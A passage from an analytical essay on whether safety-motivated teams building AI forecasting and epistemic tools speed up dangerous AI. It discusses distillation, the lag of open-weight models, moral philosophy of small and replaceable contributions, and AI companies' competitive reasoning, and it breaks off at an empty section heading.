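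A team that builds a forecaster as a demonstration can easily measure whether it works, and it doesn't matter if a large company soon does better, since the point was to get the company interested. But Finnveden was unsure whether a demonstration in one area would convince anyone, because people might instead judge AI by how clever the latest model seems or how quickly it is changing the world. Human forecasting has never caught on widely despite its successes, but Finnveden expected AI forecasting to catch on more easily because people already measure AI with numbers.

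A team that follows this strategy can't rely on premise 4 in its simple form, because the demonstration is meant to change what the most powerful developers do. If it changes nothing, it causes no acceleration but has also failed. The strategy also conflicts with premise 1, since developers who were going to build the tool anyway would not need persuading.

The team can avoid both problems by being more specific about what it expects to change. Even if developers are certain to build better general models, they may neglect tools for checking evidence or forecasting the effects of a policy. A demonstration adds to general capability if it leads a company to train a larger model, but not if it moves 20 engineers from advertising to forecast checking.

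Which of these happens depends partly on what the audience thinks made the demonstration work. Most of the improvement in Metaculus's simple bots came from better general models, so an impressive forecast from such a bot also advertises the company that made the model. A team could direct attention to its own tool by showing the plain model's answer next to the tool's and explaining which mistakes the tool caught. If the answers hardly differ, the audience would be right to credit the model.

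The effect of a demonstration also depends on its audience. A ministry that is impressed by a forecaster might buy forecasts, hire someone to interpret them or start tracking the accuracy of its own predictions, but it is very unlikely to train a frontier model. A venture capitalist looks for something that can grow, which often means a more general product. Frontier developers are the hardest case because they are the people Finnveden most wants to reach and also the best able to turn a promising result into a more capable model.

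How much investment and attention a demonstration draws depends more on how surprising it is than on how good the tool is. In late 2026, when models are already solving famous problems in mathematics, another accurate AI forecaster is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of AI in general. But developers badly want to train models to reason reliably about questions with no checkable answers, so news that a team had succeeded could lead many of their researchers to pursue the same result, even if the team kept its method secret.

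## Spread to developers behind the frontier

A published method can help a company that is a few months behind OpenAI, even if OpenAI learns nothing from it. Premise 4 could therefore be false even if a project attracts no investment or attention.

The speed-up formula doesn't count this harm. Suppose the leading developer would reach the threshold, the level at which AI becomes extremely dangerous, 90 days before the next developer. A technique that saves the second developer ten days but doesn't help the leader produces no speed-up, because the leader still reaches the threshold on the same date, but it cuts the lead to 80 days. If the leader stops short of the threshold for safety reasons, the second developer will reach it first, and the technique brings that date forward by ten days.

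### Routes to other developers

Other developers can learn from a paper which idea worked. Code gives them details that papers leave out, and a dataset saves them from collecting examples. Open weights give them a finished model, which they can fine-tune without knowing how to make one. Researchers also spread what they know when they change jobs or talk to friends at other companies.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information about it was public. A company that learns a new method still has to train a model with it, which might take another three months.

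Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and fine-tunes its own model on the answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's parameters or to know how its makers trained it. DeepSeek used its own reasoning model, R1, to improve smaller models this way. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% on a mathematics benchmark, close to R1's 97.3%. The smallest, with 1.5 billion, scored 83.9% on that benchmark, but only 28.9% on a harder mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8%.

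Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation lets a company get close to the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The company still has to do much of its own reinforcement learning, and a distilled model may do worse on tasks its makers didn't target.

Distillation limits what a team can achieve by keeping its method secret. If the public can see a forecaster's full reasoning, another developer can train a model on it.

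### The allegations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, according to Just Security, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 fake accounts to collect Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. In September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. CyberScoop quotes them as calling this "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

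China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had distilled Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The ministry objected to how the Americans described the practice but did not deny that it happens.

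Both governments and the American companies have an interest in how people see this. The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It found Chinese organisations using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Calling this "the core" may still be an exaggeration, since DeepSeek has also invented training methods that others have adopted.

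Capabilities therefore spread quickly without help from safety researchers. If Anthropic makes Claude better at judging evidence, its rivals can start copying the improvement as soon as they can use the model. This extends the reply to developers behind the frontier, but only for skills that the leaders' models already have. If a small team finds a way to train reasoning without checkable answers before any leader does, nobody could have distilled that skill from a leader's model.

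### How far behind open-weight models are

Many of the strongest developers behind the frontier release their models' weights, which makes their progress fairly easy to measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The first publicly available closed-weight model to score at least as well was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best closed-weight model by December, Fable 5.2, scored 368.

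The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading private models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading private model had not been significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, which can pass it with a slightly lower score. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

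Both methods probably understate the gap. Companies don't release all their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. Tests of particular skills often show longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in cyberattack skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a similar figure for October 2026.

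It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras and find that open-weight models caught up with the first leading model of each era in half the time they had needed in the previous era. They took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of AI agents. But three eras are a very small sample, and the analysts chose the models and benchmarks themselves. Before October 2025, Epoch AI's average for the gap was three months, and by early 2026 it had risen slightly to four.

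### Computing power and private techniques

If leaders stay ahead mainly because they have more chips, a published paper can't do much to close the gap. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *c* + *d* + *f* + *m*

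where *y* is a model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and *c* is the computation used to train it. The term *d* depends on the release period and captures techniques that the whole field shares. The term *f* captures how efficient each company is, and *m* is whatever is left over for each model.

Computing power explained 77% of the score of the best early model in the dataset and 88% of the score of the best late one. Shared techniques made training about 7.5 times as efficient over the period, while the computation used for the best model grew about 5,000-fold. The 5,000-fold figure starts from Meta's Llama 2, although OpenAI's stronger GPT-4 was already available. Starting from Epoch AI's estimate of the computation used for GPT-4 gives growth of about 190-fold, which is still far more than the gain from shared techniques.

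Techniques mattered much more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the computation needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold, with shared and private techniques contributing about equally. Some companies were up to 61 times as efficient as small developers. This advantage includes better data and distillation from stronger models as well as secret methods. The main results exclude reasoning models such as o1, and adding the few in the data made computing power somewhat less dominant at the frontier.

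A published technique is unlikely to put a company with few chips in the lead, but it can help that company match last year's frontier models sooner and for less money.

This complicates a common defence of premise 3, that the leaders already know what a team is about to publish. If they do, publication won't speed them up, but it will help other developers catch up. For example, a team that rediscovers and publishes one of OpenAI's private techniques may shorten OpenAI's lead without affecting when the first dangerous system arrives. If the technique is new to the leaders, they can use it too, and Epoch AI points out that a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold when both sides become equally efficient.

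### Whether the gap closes in the long run

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) models a leader that spends exponentially more on training each year and a laggard whose spending stays the same. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. If performance has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the laggard eventually gets almost as close to it as the leader. Otherwise, the leader can stay ahead or pull further away.

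The same two models can show both patterns. As an illustration, suppose a task fails if any step goes wrong. If each step has a small chance *e* of error, a model can complete a task of about 0.69/*e* steps half the time.

| | Laggard | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per step, early | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 points |
| Longest task, early | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |
| Success per step, later | 99.9% | 99.999% | 0.099 points |
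| Longest task, later | 693 steps | 69,314 steps | 68,621 steps |

People who check an AI's work after every step will soon hardly notice the difference between a frontier model and one behind it, but the difference will be increasingly noticeable to those who want an AI to run a long project alone.

Forecasting accuracy has a limit, so developers behind the frontier should eventually produce forecasts nearly as good as the leader's. Those would be good enough for most ministries and newspapers, but might not be for a trader, who can lose money to anyone with a slightly better forecast.

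Some dangers also depend on a fixed level of skill. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it may not matter much that another model is better. Fogelson and colleagues expect laggards to reach such levels eventually, even if leaders keep some techniques secret, as long as the field continues to share some progress. Publishing a method adds to that progress and so brings the date forward, though their model gives no estimate of how far.

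### What a shorter lead changes

A company that discovers a danger in a private model can add filters, block users or withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a developer that releases a model's weights loses these options permanently, because people can remove the safeguards and run copies on their own computers. The lead gives defenders time to prepare before a dangerous skill becomes available without restrictions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports, for example, that in October the open-weight GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

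A shorter lead can also push leading developers to release models sooner. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. Few companies could wait that long now and still be first. If Anthropic had tested Fable 5.1 for another 64 days before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro might have matched it on the day of Fable's release. But if Moonshot trained Kimi on Fable's outputs, Kimi would have been delayed too.

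There is some evidence that leading companies respond to this pressure. After R1 was released, OpenAI said it would bring forward some of its own releases. The average time between major releases by the leading companies also fell from 213 days in the first of Cloutier and colleagues' three eras to 51 in the third. But by then OpenAI and Anthropic were competing mainly with each other, so the shorter interval doesn't show how much pressure came from developers behind the frontier.

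Competition from developers behind the frontier could even slow the leaders down. If cheap models soon match anything a leader builds, the leader has less time to earn back what it spent, and investors may not pay for the next, larger model. Fogelson and colleagues make this point about skills with an upper limit. Nobody has measured whether this competition slows the leaders more than it speeds them up, so the loss of control over released weights is a stronger reason for caution than any effect on the leaders' pace.

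### Reasons to want wider access

Spreading the capability is the purpose of many epistemic projects. A journalist with leaked documents may not want to send them to an American company, and a foreign ministry may not want its reasoning tools to depend on one. AISI notes that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to their own work, and keep using them after the developer loses interest. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. By AISI's estimate, a long test that cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 would cost $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model completed less of it.

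Companies may also ignore people who can't pay much. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa use a model that diagnoses disease in cassava leaves and runs on a phone with no signal.

A smaller gap can also limit the power of the leading companies. Fogelson and colleagues warn that if only a few companies or countries have the best AI, they can dictate how others use it and keep most of the profits. If one company controlled the only good tools for deciding what is true, it could use them to favour its own interests, and no one would be able to check.

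Wider access makes it harder for one developer to misuse AI, but it also requires more developers to be careful. The need for more developers to be careful matters more if one badly controlled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, though spreading capability may make the world safer if many well-behaved systems can contain a bad one.

A team can sometimes give people the benefits of a tool without helping other developers much. A ministry that wants to ask questions about its own documents needs a reliable tool it can run privately, but it doesn't need to know how to train a better model. The team could publish software that works with any open-weight model and keep a powerful new training method to itself. This would be harder with a forecasting tool whose value lies in the trained model, because releasing the weights also lets other developers distil it.

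### Following one open dataset

Suppose a small team releases 50,000 forecasting questions with known outcomes, the code that made them, and an open-weight forecaster trained on them. OpenForesight, a dataset made from news articles, is a real example. Training on it also improved models' calibration on other subjects.

**The leader** gains almost nothing, because it could cheaply make newer questions of its own.

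**A strong laggard** such as Moonshot gains slightly more. It can afford similar data too, but the release saves it some experiments and might make its next model better calibrated. If the improvement were worth two days of ordinary progress, a 93-day lag would fall to 91. Defenders would have two fewer days to prepare, which matters, but competitors could easily remove more of the lead by distilling the leader's next model.

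A weak laggard, such as a university group or a new start-up, gains the most because it may be unable to afford the experiments. Its forecaster could gain months of progress. But it has far too few chips to approach the frontier in general capability, so it doesn't threaten the leader.

The public gains mostly privacy and independence, because anyone can already pay a few dollars for a forecast about as good as a top human's. A newspaper could run the open forecaster on its own computer to ask about a confidential story, and researchers could check the training questions for political bias. But a police force could use it to predict protests without any company knowing. Most people will see no benefit until someone turns the forecaster into a tool they can use.

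On these assumptions, the dataset does little for the developers most able to shorten the lead, so releasing it is probably reasonable. The answer could change if the team also published a training method that the leaders had kept secret. Moonshot has enough chips to use such a method well, and if the method made training twice as efficient, it would help Moonshot as much as doubling its training compute. The leaders would gain nothing because they would already be using it.

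## What happens when many people reason this way

If 300 projects each bring dangerous AI one day closer and their effects add, people lose 300 days of preparation. This is the problem with judging each project only by its own marginal effect, as in premise 5 of the reply. Andrea Miotti and colleagues at Conjecture call such reasoning "dangerous decision theory" in *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*.

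Defenders of this argument often confuse two excuses. One is that a project's contribution is tiny, as when a published method saves OpenAI an hour of work. The other is that the project makes no difference, because someone else would have done the same thing. Either can be true of a real project, but they raise different ethical problems.

### Tiny contributions

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined both excuses in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". In his best-known example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each takes one villager's lunch. Before the next raid they start to have moral doubts, but one of them points out that each bowl holds 100 beans and that nobody would notice one missing bean. So this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any one of them.

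Glover concludes that a harm too small to notice is still a harm. If a hundred similar acts together make a noticeable difference, each person who acts has caused a hundredth of it. He calls this the principle of divisibility and applies it only to harms that come in degrees. Someone who leaves a heater on during a power shortage might prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second, and each further heater prolongs it a little more. Elections are different, because a candidate either wins or loses. If one side is certain to win by a thousand votes, one more vote can't change the result.

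Losing time to prepare for dangerous AI is mostly like the blackout, since each lost day slightly reduces the work that gets done. It can also be like the election, if losing a single day means a safeguard isn't ready.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives a version of the beans example that involves torture. A thousand torturers each have a victim, and each turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together the turns cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer exactly as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. He argues that even someone who denies that there can be unnoticeable harms should accept this, because the torturers know that together they inflict great suffering.

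Glover is inclined to say that if only one person in the country ignores an appeal to save electricity, and the effect never becomes noticeable, that person does no harm. Parfit imagines a day when only one torturer turns up for work and the victims are already in pain from natural causes. He is inclined to think this torturer still acts wrongly, but he knows many people disagree. So on Glover's view, a team whose effect is truly unnoticeable has to know how many others are doing the same to judge whether it does harm.

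Few speed-ups are that small. If the 5,000 people in the earlier example each lose a whole day, they lose about 14 person-years in total. Glover describes the illusion that makes such losses look negligible, using the example of people who think a donation is pointless because famine will continue anyway, even though the money might save someone's life.

People make a similar mistake when they ignore small chances. Parfit considers nuclear engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million. If each of the many parts in many reactors has that chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, there will be a catastrophe fairly soon. Likewise, if 300 teams each have an independent 1% chance of publishing something that transforms AI research, there is a 95% chance that at least one will.

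### When most contributions change nothing

Sometimes a small contribution seems to have no effect. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, discusses thousands of factories that scatter poison so widely that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any of them. Kagan rejects dividing the harm equally among the factory owners, because an owner's share doesn't measure what would have changed if that owner's factory had stopped polluting.

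His answer is to look at the chance of making a difference. Suppose a shop orders chickens a hundred at a time. Most purchases change nothing, but one in every hundred triggers an order for a hundred more. A customer who doesn't know how many the shop has sold has a 1% chance of triggering that order, so their purchase adds one chicken on average.

The same reasoning applies to AI training. Leading developers have recently released a major model about every 51 days, according to a count by Cloutier and colleagues. If a project gives them a technique one day sooner, that day will usually make no difference. But there might be a 1 in 51 chance that it gets the technique into an earlier model, so that the improvement arrives 51 days sooner, which makes the expected gain still one day.

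The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and farms may not respond to small changes in orders, so the chance that one purchase matters could be far below 1%. AI development has slack too. A company may settle the design of a large training run months ahead and ignore any improvement too small to justify changing it. Alastair Norcross replies that the expected-value argument survives, because critics like Budolfson have shown only that the causes are complicated.

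Suppose a thousand small improvements together make a model arrive 100 days sooner. Someone who knows nothing else about a given improvement should expect it to account for a tenth of a day. A team should expect less if it knows the developers have already settled on a design, and far more if it knows they are holding a training run for exactly this technique.

Julia Nefsky's deeper objection, summarised in *Re-defining Sustainability*, is that expected consequences can't explain why we should avoid contributing to an outcome if there is no precise fact about whether it is harmful. With haze, for example, no particular speck of soot turns a clear sky into a gloomy one. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, suggests that transatlantic flights may also together do harm that no single flight triggers. Howard Nye defends the expected-consequences approach in the same book, partly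 by using existing methods for imprecise probabilities.

There may be no exact day when AI becomes extremely dangerous, so Nefsky's objection could apply here. But it challenges one explanation of why small contributions matter, and is not a reason to think they don't matter.

### Contributions that someone else would have made

Glover's main example of a replaceable person is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist wishes nobody did this work, but correctly believes that someone else would take the job if the scientist refused it. Glover notes that this could excuse almost any wrong, since there is always someone willing to work as a hired killer. He still thinks that anyone who judges acts by their consequences will find the excuse hard to refute.

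Parfit agrees that replaceability matters. Suppose I can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If I know that someone else will save the life, I should save the arm. Saving the life wouldn't count as a benefit of my act, because that person will live either way. By the same reasoning, an act doesn't harm someone who would have suffered just as much without it. This is the best philosophical support for premise 5.

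But Parfit thinks it is a mistake to stop there. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal, neither shooter changes whether the victim dies. If we judge each act on its own, neither shooter does anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit therefore says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

He then has to say who belongs to the set. In another of his cases, X gives me a poison that will kill me painfully within minutes. Y can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills me at once and painlessly. Y does it because I am about to die anyway. Parfit thinks Y acts rightly and X is the real murderer. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That group is X alone, because Y would not have killed me if X hadn't poisoned me. In the shooting,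 the group is both people, because neither could have prevented the death alone.

Before relying on the reply, an AI team can ask whether it would hold its method back if every other developer stopped working on it. If it would still publish, then "it's coming anyway" is not its real reason. Suppose a team publishes a method only because it knows OpenAI is about to publish the same one, and an early explanation will help governments. Without OpenAI's work, the team would have kept the method private, so it is in the same position as Y. A team that would have published regardless is more like one of the two shooters, even if OpenAI really was about to publish.

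Katz similarly argues that a shopper's purchase can contribute causally to a harm even if the same harm would certainly have occurred without it. Likewise, a safety team whose paper teaches a developer a technique has contributed to what the developer knows, even if the developer would have learned the technique anyway. Katz recognises that this leaves open whether such a small contribution is a good enough reason to refrain.

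Miotti and colleagues ask what would happen if every alignment researcher reasoned this way. Glover discusses a difficulty with such questions that the philosopher David Lyons identified. To be fair to the chemical weapons scientist, we have to ask what would happen if everyone took such a job *when an equally good scientist would otherwise take it*. Nothing would change. Similarly, if every safety team published only what OpenAI was certain to publish that week, together they would hardly accelerate capabilities at all.

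The teams' accelerations add up if each effect is small but real, if the teams wrongly believe that someone else would do the same work without them, or if that "someone else" is another safety team relying on the same excuse. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* is therefore a good warning about these three situations, but it doesn't show that marginal reasoning is always mistaken.

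Glover thinks the best answer to the weapons scientist is to point to the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could be doing something more useful. Taking the job also makes the work more respectable among colleagues, while refusing on principle might discourage some of them from doing it. These effects are larger for influential people, such as a well-known safety researcher who starts publishing ways to make models more capable. The effects can also reinforce themselves in what Glover calls a spiral, as when people sell a currency because others are selling it.

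Some people would refuse to take part whatever the consequences. Glover associates this view with Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that lies might come to rule the world, but not through him. Glover admires people like this but warns that they may protect their own moral purity in a way that leaves other people worse off. A safety researcher who gives up a valuable forecasting project that would have made no difference to AI progress could be making that mistake.

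### Dividing the responsibility

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide a joint result among the people who produced it. If those people joined one at a time, each would add some amount to the result. A person's Shapley value is the average of what they would add over every possible order of joining.

Suppose developers A and B could find a technique that brings dangerous AI ten days closer. The table compares each developer's marginal effect, which is what it adds when the other goes ahead, with its Shapley value.

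| Situation | Marginal effect of A | Marginal effect of B | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either could find it alone | 0 days | 0 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| They can find it only together | 10 days | 10 days | 5 days | 5 days |
| B could find it alone, while A alone would find a version worth 4 days | 0 days | 6 days | 2 days | 8 days |

In the last row, if A arrives first, A adds four days and B adds the other six. If B arrives first, B adds all ten and A adds none. Averaged over the two orders, A adds two days and B adds eight.

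Shapley values always add up to the joint effect, here ten days. Marginal effects can add up to less, as in the top row, or more, as in the middle row. The reply best fits the top row, where both developers can say that they made no difference, although people have lost ten days in total. Each developer's Shapley value shrinks as the number of replaceable developers grows. If twenty developers could each have found the technique alone, each is responsible for half a day.

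Choosing projects this way would be a mistake, as two of Parfit's rescue cases show. In the first, four people standing on a platform can save a hundred trapped miners, and five people are available. If all five go, each has a Shapley value of 20 lives. One of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere. Comparing 20 with ten, that person would stay at the platform, and the ten would die even though the other four could have saved the miners without help.

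In the other case, only four people are available and all are needed, so each has a Shapley value of 25 lives. If one of them could save 50 people elsewhere, they would compare 50 with 25 and leave the hundred miners to die. Marginal effects give the right answer in both cases. Shapley values are better suited to dividing blame or credit afterwards, and to warning a team that a harm can be large even when everyone's marginal effect is zero.

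### The best case for marginal reasoning

The projects' effects add up to 300 days only if they are independent. If all 300 teams find the same technique, and it is worth one day, people lose one day in total. Each team's estimate of one day would be correct, but adding the estimates would count the same day 300 times. A critic therefore has to show that the projects do different things.

But overlap doesn't always help the defence. When a team measures its effect against a world in which the other 299 go ahead, overlap makes that effect look smaller than the damage all 300 do together. Christiano conceded in his argument with Habryka over ChatGPT that a very large total doesn't show that people are exaggerating.

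A better defence is that expected value calculations already count small effects. Parfit's example is voting, where one estimate put a voter's chance of deciding an American presidential election at about one in a hundred million in a large, closely contested state. The country then had 200 million people, so voting is worth it if the better candidate would benefit each of them by more than half the burden of voting. Similarly, a team that multiplies one lost day by the number of people who lose it is already taking the harm seriously. If its project does more good than that harm, it should go ahead, and so should 299 other teams in the same position, because the 300 projects together do more good than the 300 lost days do harm.

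This reasoning works only if each team considers what the others will do. Suppose 300 teams each have a project that does two units of good but loses a day. The first 200 lost days do one unit of harm each, and the next 100 do five units each because they delay a vital safeguard. If every team assumes its day will do only one unit of harm, all 300 go ahead, doing 600 units of good and 700 of harm. But a team that expects the others to go ahead can prevent five units of harm by dropping out, while giving up only two units of good. If 100 teams drop out, the rest do 400 units of good and 200 of harm.

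So marginal reasoning can reach the right answer here, but the teams need to know roughly how many others there are, and they still have to decide who drops out. Parfit adds that doing the best one can alone isn't always enough, and that someone who could have persuaded a group to do better together ought to have done so.

### AI companies that point to their rivals

The companies that build the most capable models have made the same argument about themselves. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, describes its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers focused on safety should be at the frontier.

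Each decision gave the next company a better excuse. OpenAI became a new rival to Google, and Anthropic became one to OpenAI. This is the kind of spiral Glover described, because the belief that AI is coming anyway becomes truer as more people act on it.

In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer over nine months, mainly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. He distrusted the excuse that others would have done it anyway, because it assumes too much certainty about what would have happened otherwise. For example, a new competitor also shows investors that competition is possible.

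The post's author replied that releasing a product some months early is very different from bringing powerful AI forward by that much. He argued that the leading companies already had enough money to work at nearly full speed between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and that an earlier ChatGPT also got governments' attention earlier. This is a strong objection, and three to five months is probably too high an estimate for those nine months. But he had himself been more worried about starting a careful AI company in mid-2022 than after ChatGPT came out, when he thought another such company would speed things up much less. Joining a race seems to do less harm once enough others have joined it.

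Other commenters that year guessed how much people and ideas concerned with AI risk had together sped up AI by helping to start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. One guessed about five years. Another thought it was less than four, because cheaper chips would soon have led someone else to try the same things. Nobody offered a calculation, but even a tenth of these guesses is far more than the few days Christiano attributed to his own work at OpenAI. Many people can each estimate that their own effect is small and still belong to a group that changed the timing a great deal.

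The argument also appears in the companies' safety policies. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 allowed it to lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones, since Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk publicly if it did so. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 has a similar clause for cases where another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and judge that relaxing its own rules wouldn't meaningfully increase them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short.

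How much risk a second unsafe system adds depends on the danger. If one public model already gives usable instructions for a biological weapon, another that gives the same instructions may add very little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each new model adds its own chance of that happening. Suppose each unsafe system has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second one raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, and five bring it to 41%. The second company adds almost as much risk as the first, so it can't use its rival's system as an excuse.

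A company that relaxes its safeguards only because its rivals have might compare itself to Y, who kills someone already dying. The comparison fails if the rivals are also waiting to see what the company does. Each company's prediction of what will happen "anyway" then depends partly on the others' plans, and an agreement between them could change the outcome.

### Whether tool builders are numerous enough

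Safety-motivated teams that build epistemic tools probably number in the dozens. Metaculus's summer 2026 forecasting tournament for bots had 274 entrants, but people don't need an interest in AI safety to build a bot, and most bots contribute nothing to the models they run on. The figure of 300 projects at a day each is therefore too high for this group.

Suppose 50 teams build interfaces and services around existing models, and each speeds up AI by an hour. Another ten publish new training methods, and each speeds it up by three days. If these effects add, the 50 teams speed up AI by about two days in total, and the ten by 30. These numbers are only illustrative, but the actual total is probably just as lopsided. The objection therefore has little force against another interface for comparing forecasts, but real force against a team that publishes training methods, even if only nine others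 do the same.

The teams also read the same forums, apply to the same few funders and defend their work with the same argument, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If each team independently misjudged how long developers would take to catch up, some of the errors would cancel out. But if they have all accepted that it would happen within three months, and a year is more realistic, nearly all their estimates are too low. When a respected team publishes a powerful method and explains that it was coming anyway, it also becomes easier for the next team to do the same.

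Some philosophers go further and say that people who reason alike should each choose as if choosing for everyone, even though one person's choice doesn't cause the others'. Tool builders can see the problem without accepting this, because their shared mistakes and their influence on each other involve only ordinary cause and effect.

It may also be unfair for some teams to publish risky methods while others hold theirs back. Glover thinks it is unfair to stop helping push a car uphill, because the others then have to push harder, but he sees no such unfairness in staying at home on election day. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), class notes on his essay, replies that someone who cares about fairness may object to free-riding even when it burdens nobody. On either view, a team that publishes freely can be accused of unfairness, because it shortens the time that the others tried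 to gain by withholding their own results.

Funders are in the best position to estimate how much projects speed up AI capabilities in total. A foundation that supports forty of them can also notice when two teams are about to publish the same method, and ask both to wait. The teams can do some of this themselves. A team that says somebody else will publish the method soon should find out who, because it can call another safety team but can do little about OpenAI.

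## Whether AI development will continue regardless

A tool builder can do little about OpenAI, but a government could order it to slow down, and the largest AI companies could agree to slow down together. "It's coming anyway" can therefore mean that frontier developers will build a capability whether or not a particular small team does, or that they will build it whatever anybody does. Premise 1 needs only the first claim. The second is much harder to defend, and if it is false, premise 1 only describes how companies behave under present policy, so a change of policy could make it less true within months.

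### The case for inevitability

Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, made the stronger claim bluntly in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). It argues that technologies appear by themselves once the conditions for them exist. It compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where trying to steer the water only delays its arrival at the valley floor. On this view, Mechanize may as well build agents that replace workers, because someone else will if it doesn't.

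Luke Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects total determinism and argues that people can still choose which technologies to develop first. In *Water Above the Ocean*, even the blogger keller, who accepts the label "technodeterminist", claims only that the way a society produces things largely predicts what it will be like, which doesn't tell us when changes will happen.

The reply depends on timing, and Mechanize concedes that people can delay AI development. Delaying dangerous AI from 2027 to 2032 would not prevent it, but would give everyone five more years to prepare.

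Competition is a better reason to expect AI development to continue, and it doesn't depend on a theory of history. In its leaked share prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A company that stops alone gives up that money while its rivals carry on. Governments competing with each other face the same problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants AI development to slow down but thinks stopping it is infeasible. He also thinks stopping it is undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

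### Biological weapons

Governments have sometimes given up a technology they could have developed further. In 1969 President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, and nearly every country has joined.

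The Soviet Union joined the convention too, then secretly ran a huge programme for years. The convention had no inspectors. An American weapons scientist who said in 1969 that somebody would build these weapons anyway would have been right about the Soviet Union, but wrong to conclude that America would keep building them. The treaty changed who did the work and how openly they could do it, but didn't stop it everywhere.

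America had less reason to continue its biological weapons programme than developers have to continue building AI. Biological weapons are unreliable on a battlefield, America already had nuclear weapons, and no company lost a large market when the programme closed. AI earns a great deal of money and promises military advantages. But a large data centre is much easier to find than a germ laboratory, because it needs specialised chips and a lot of power. Research on better algorithms is hard to find, as a germ laboratory is.

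### Whether rivals would have to keep racing

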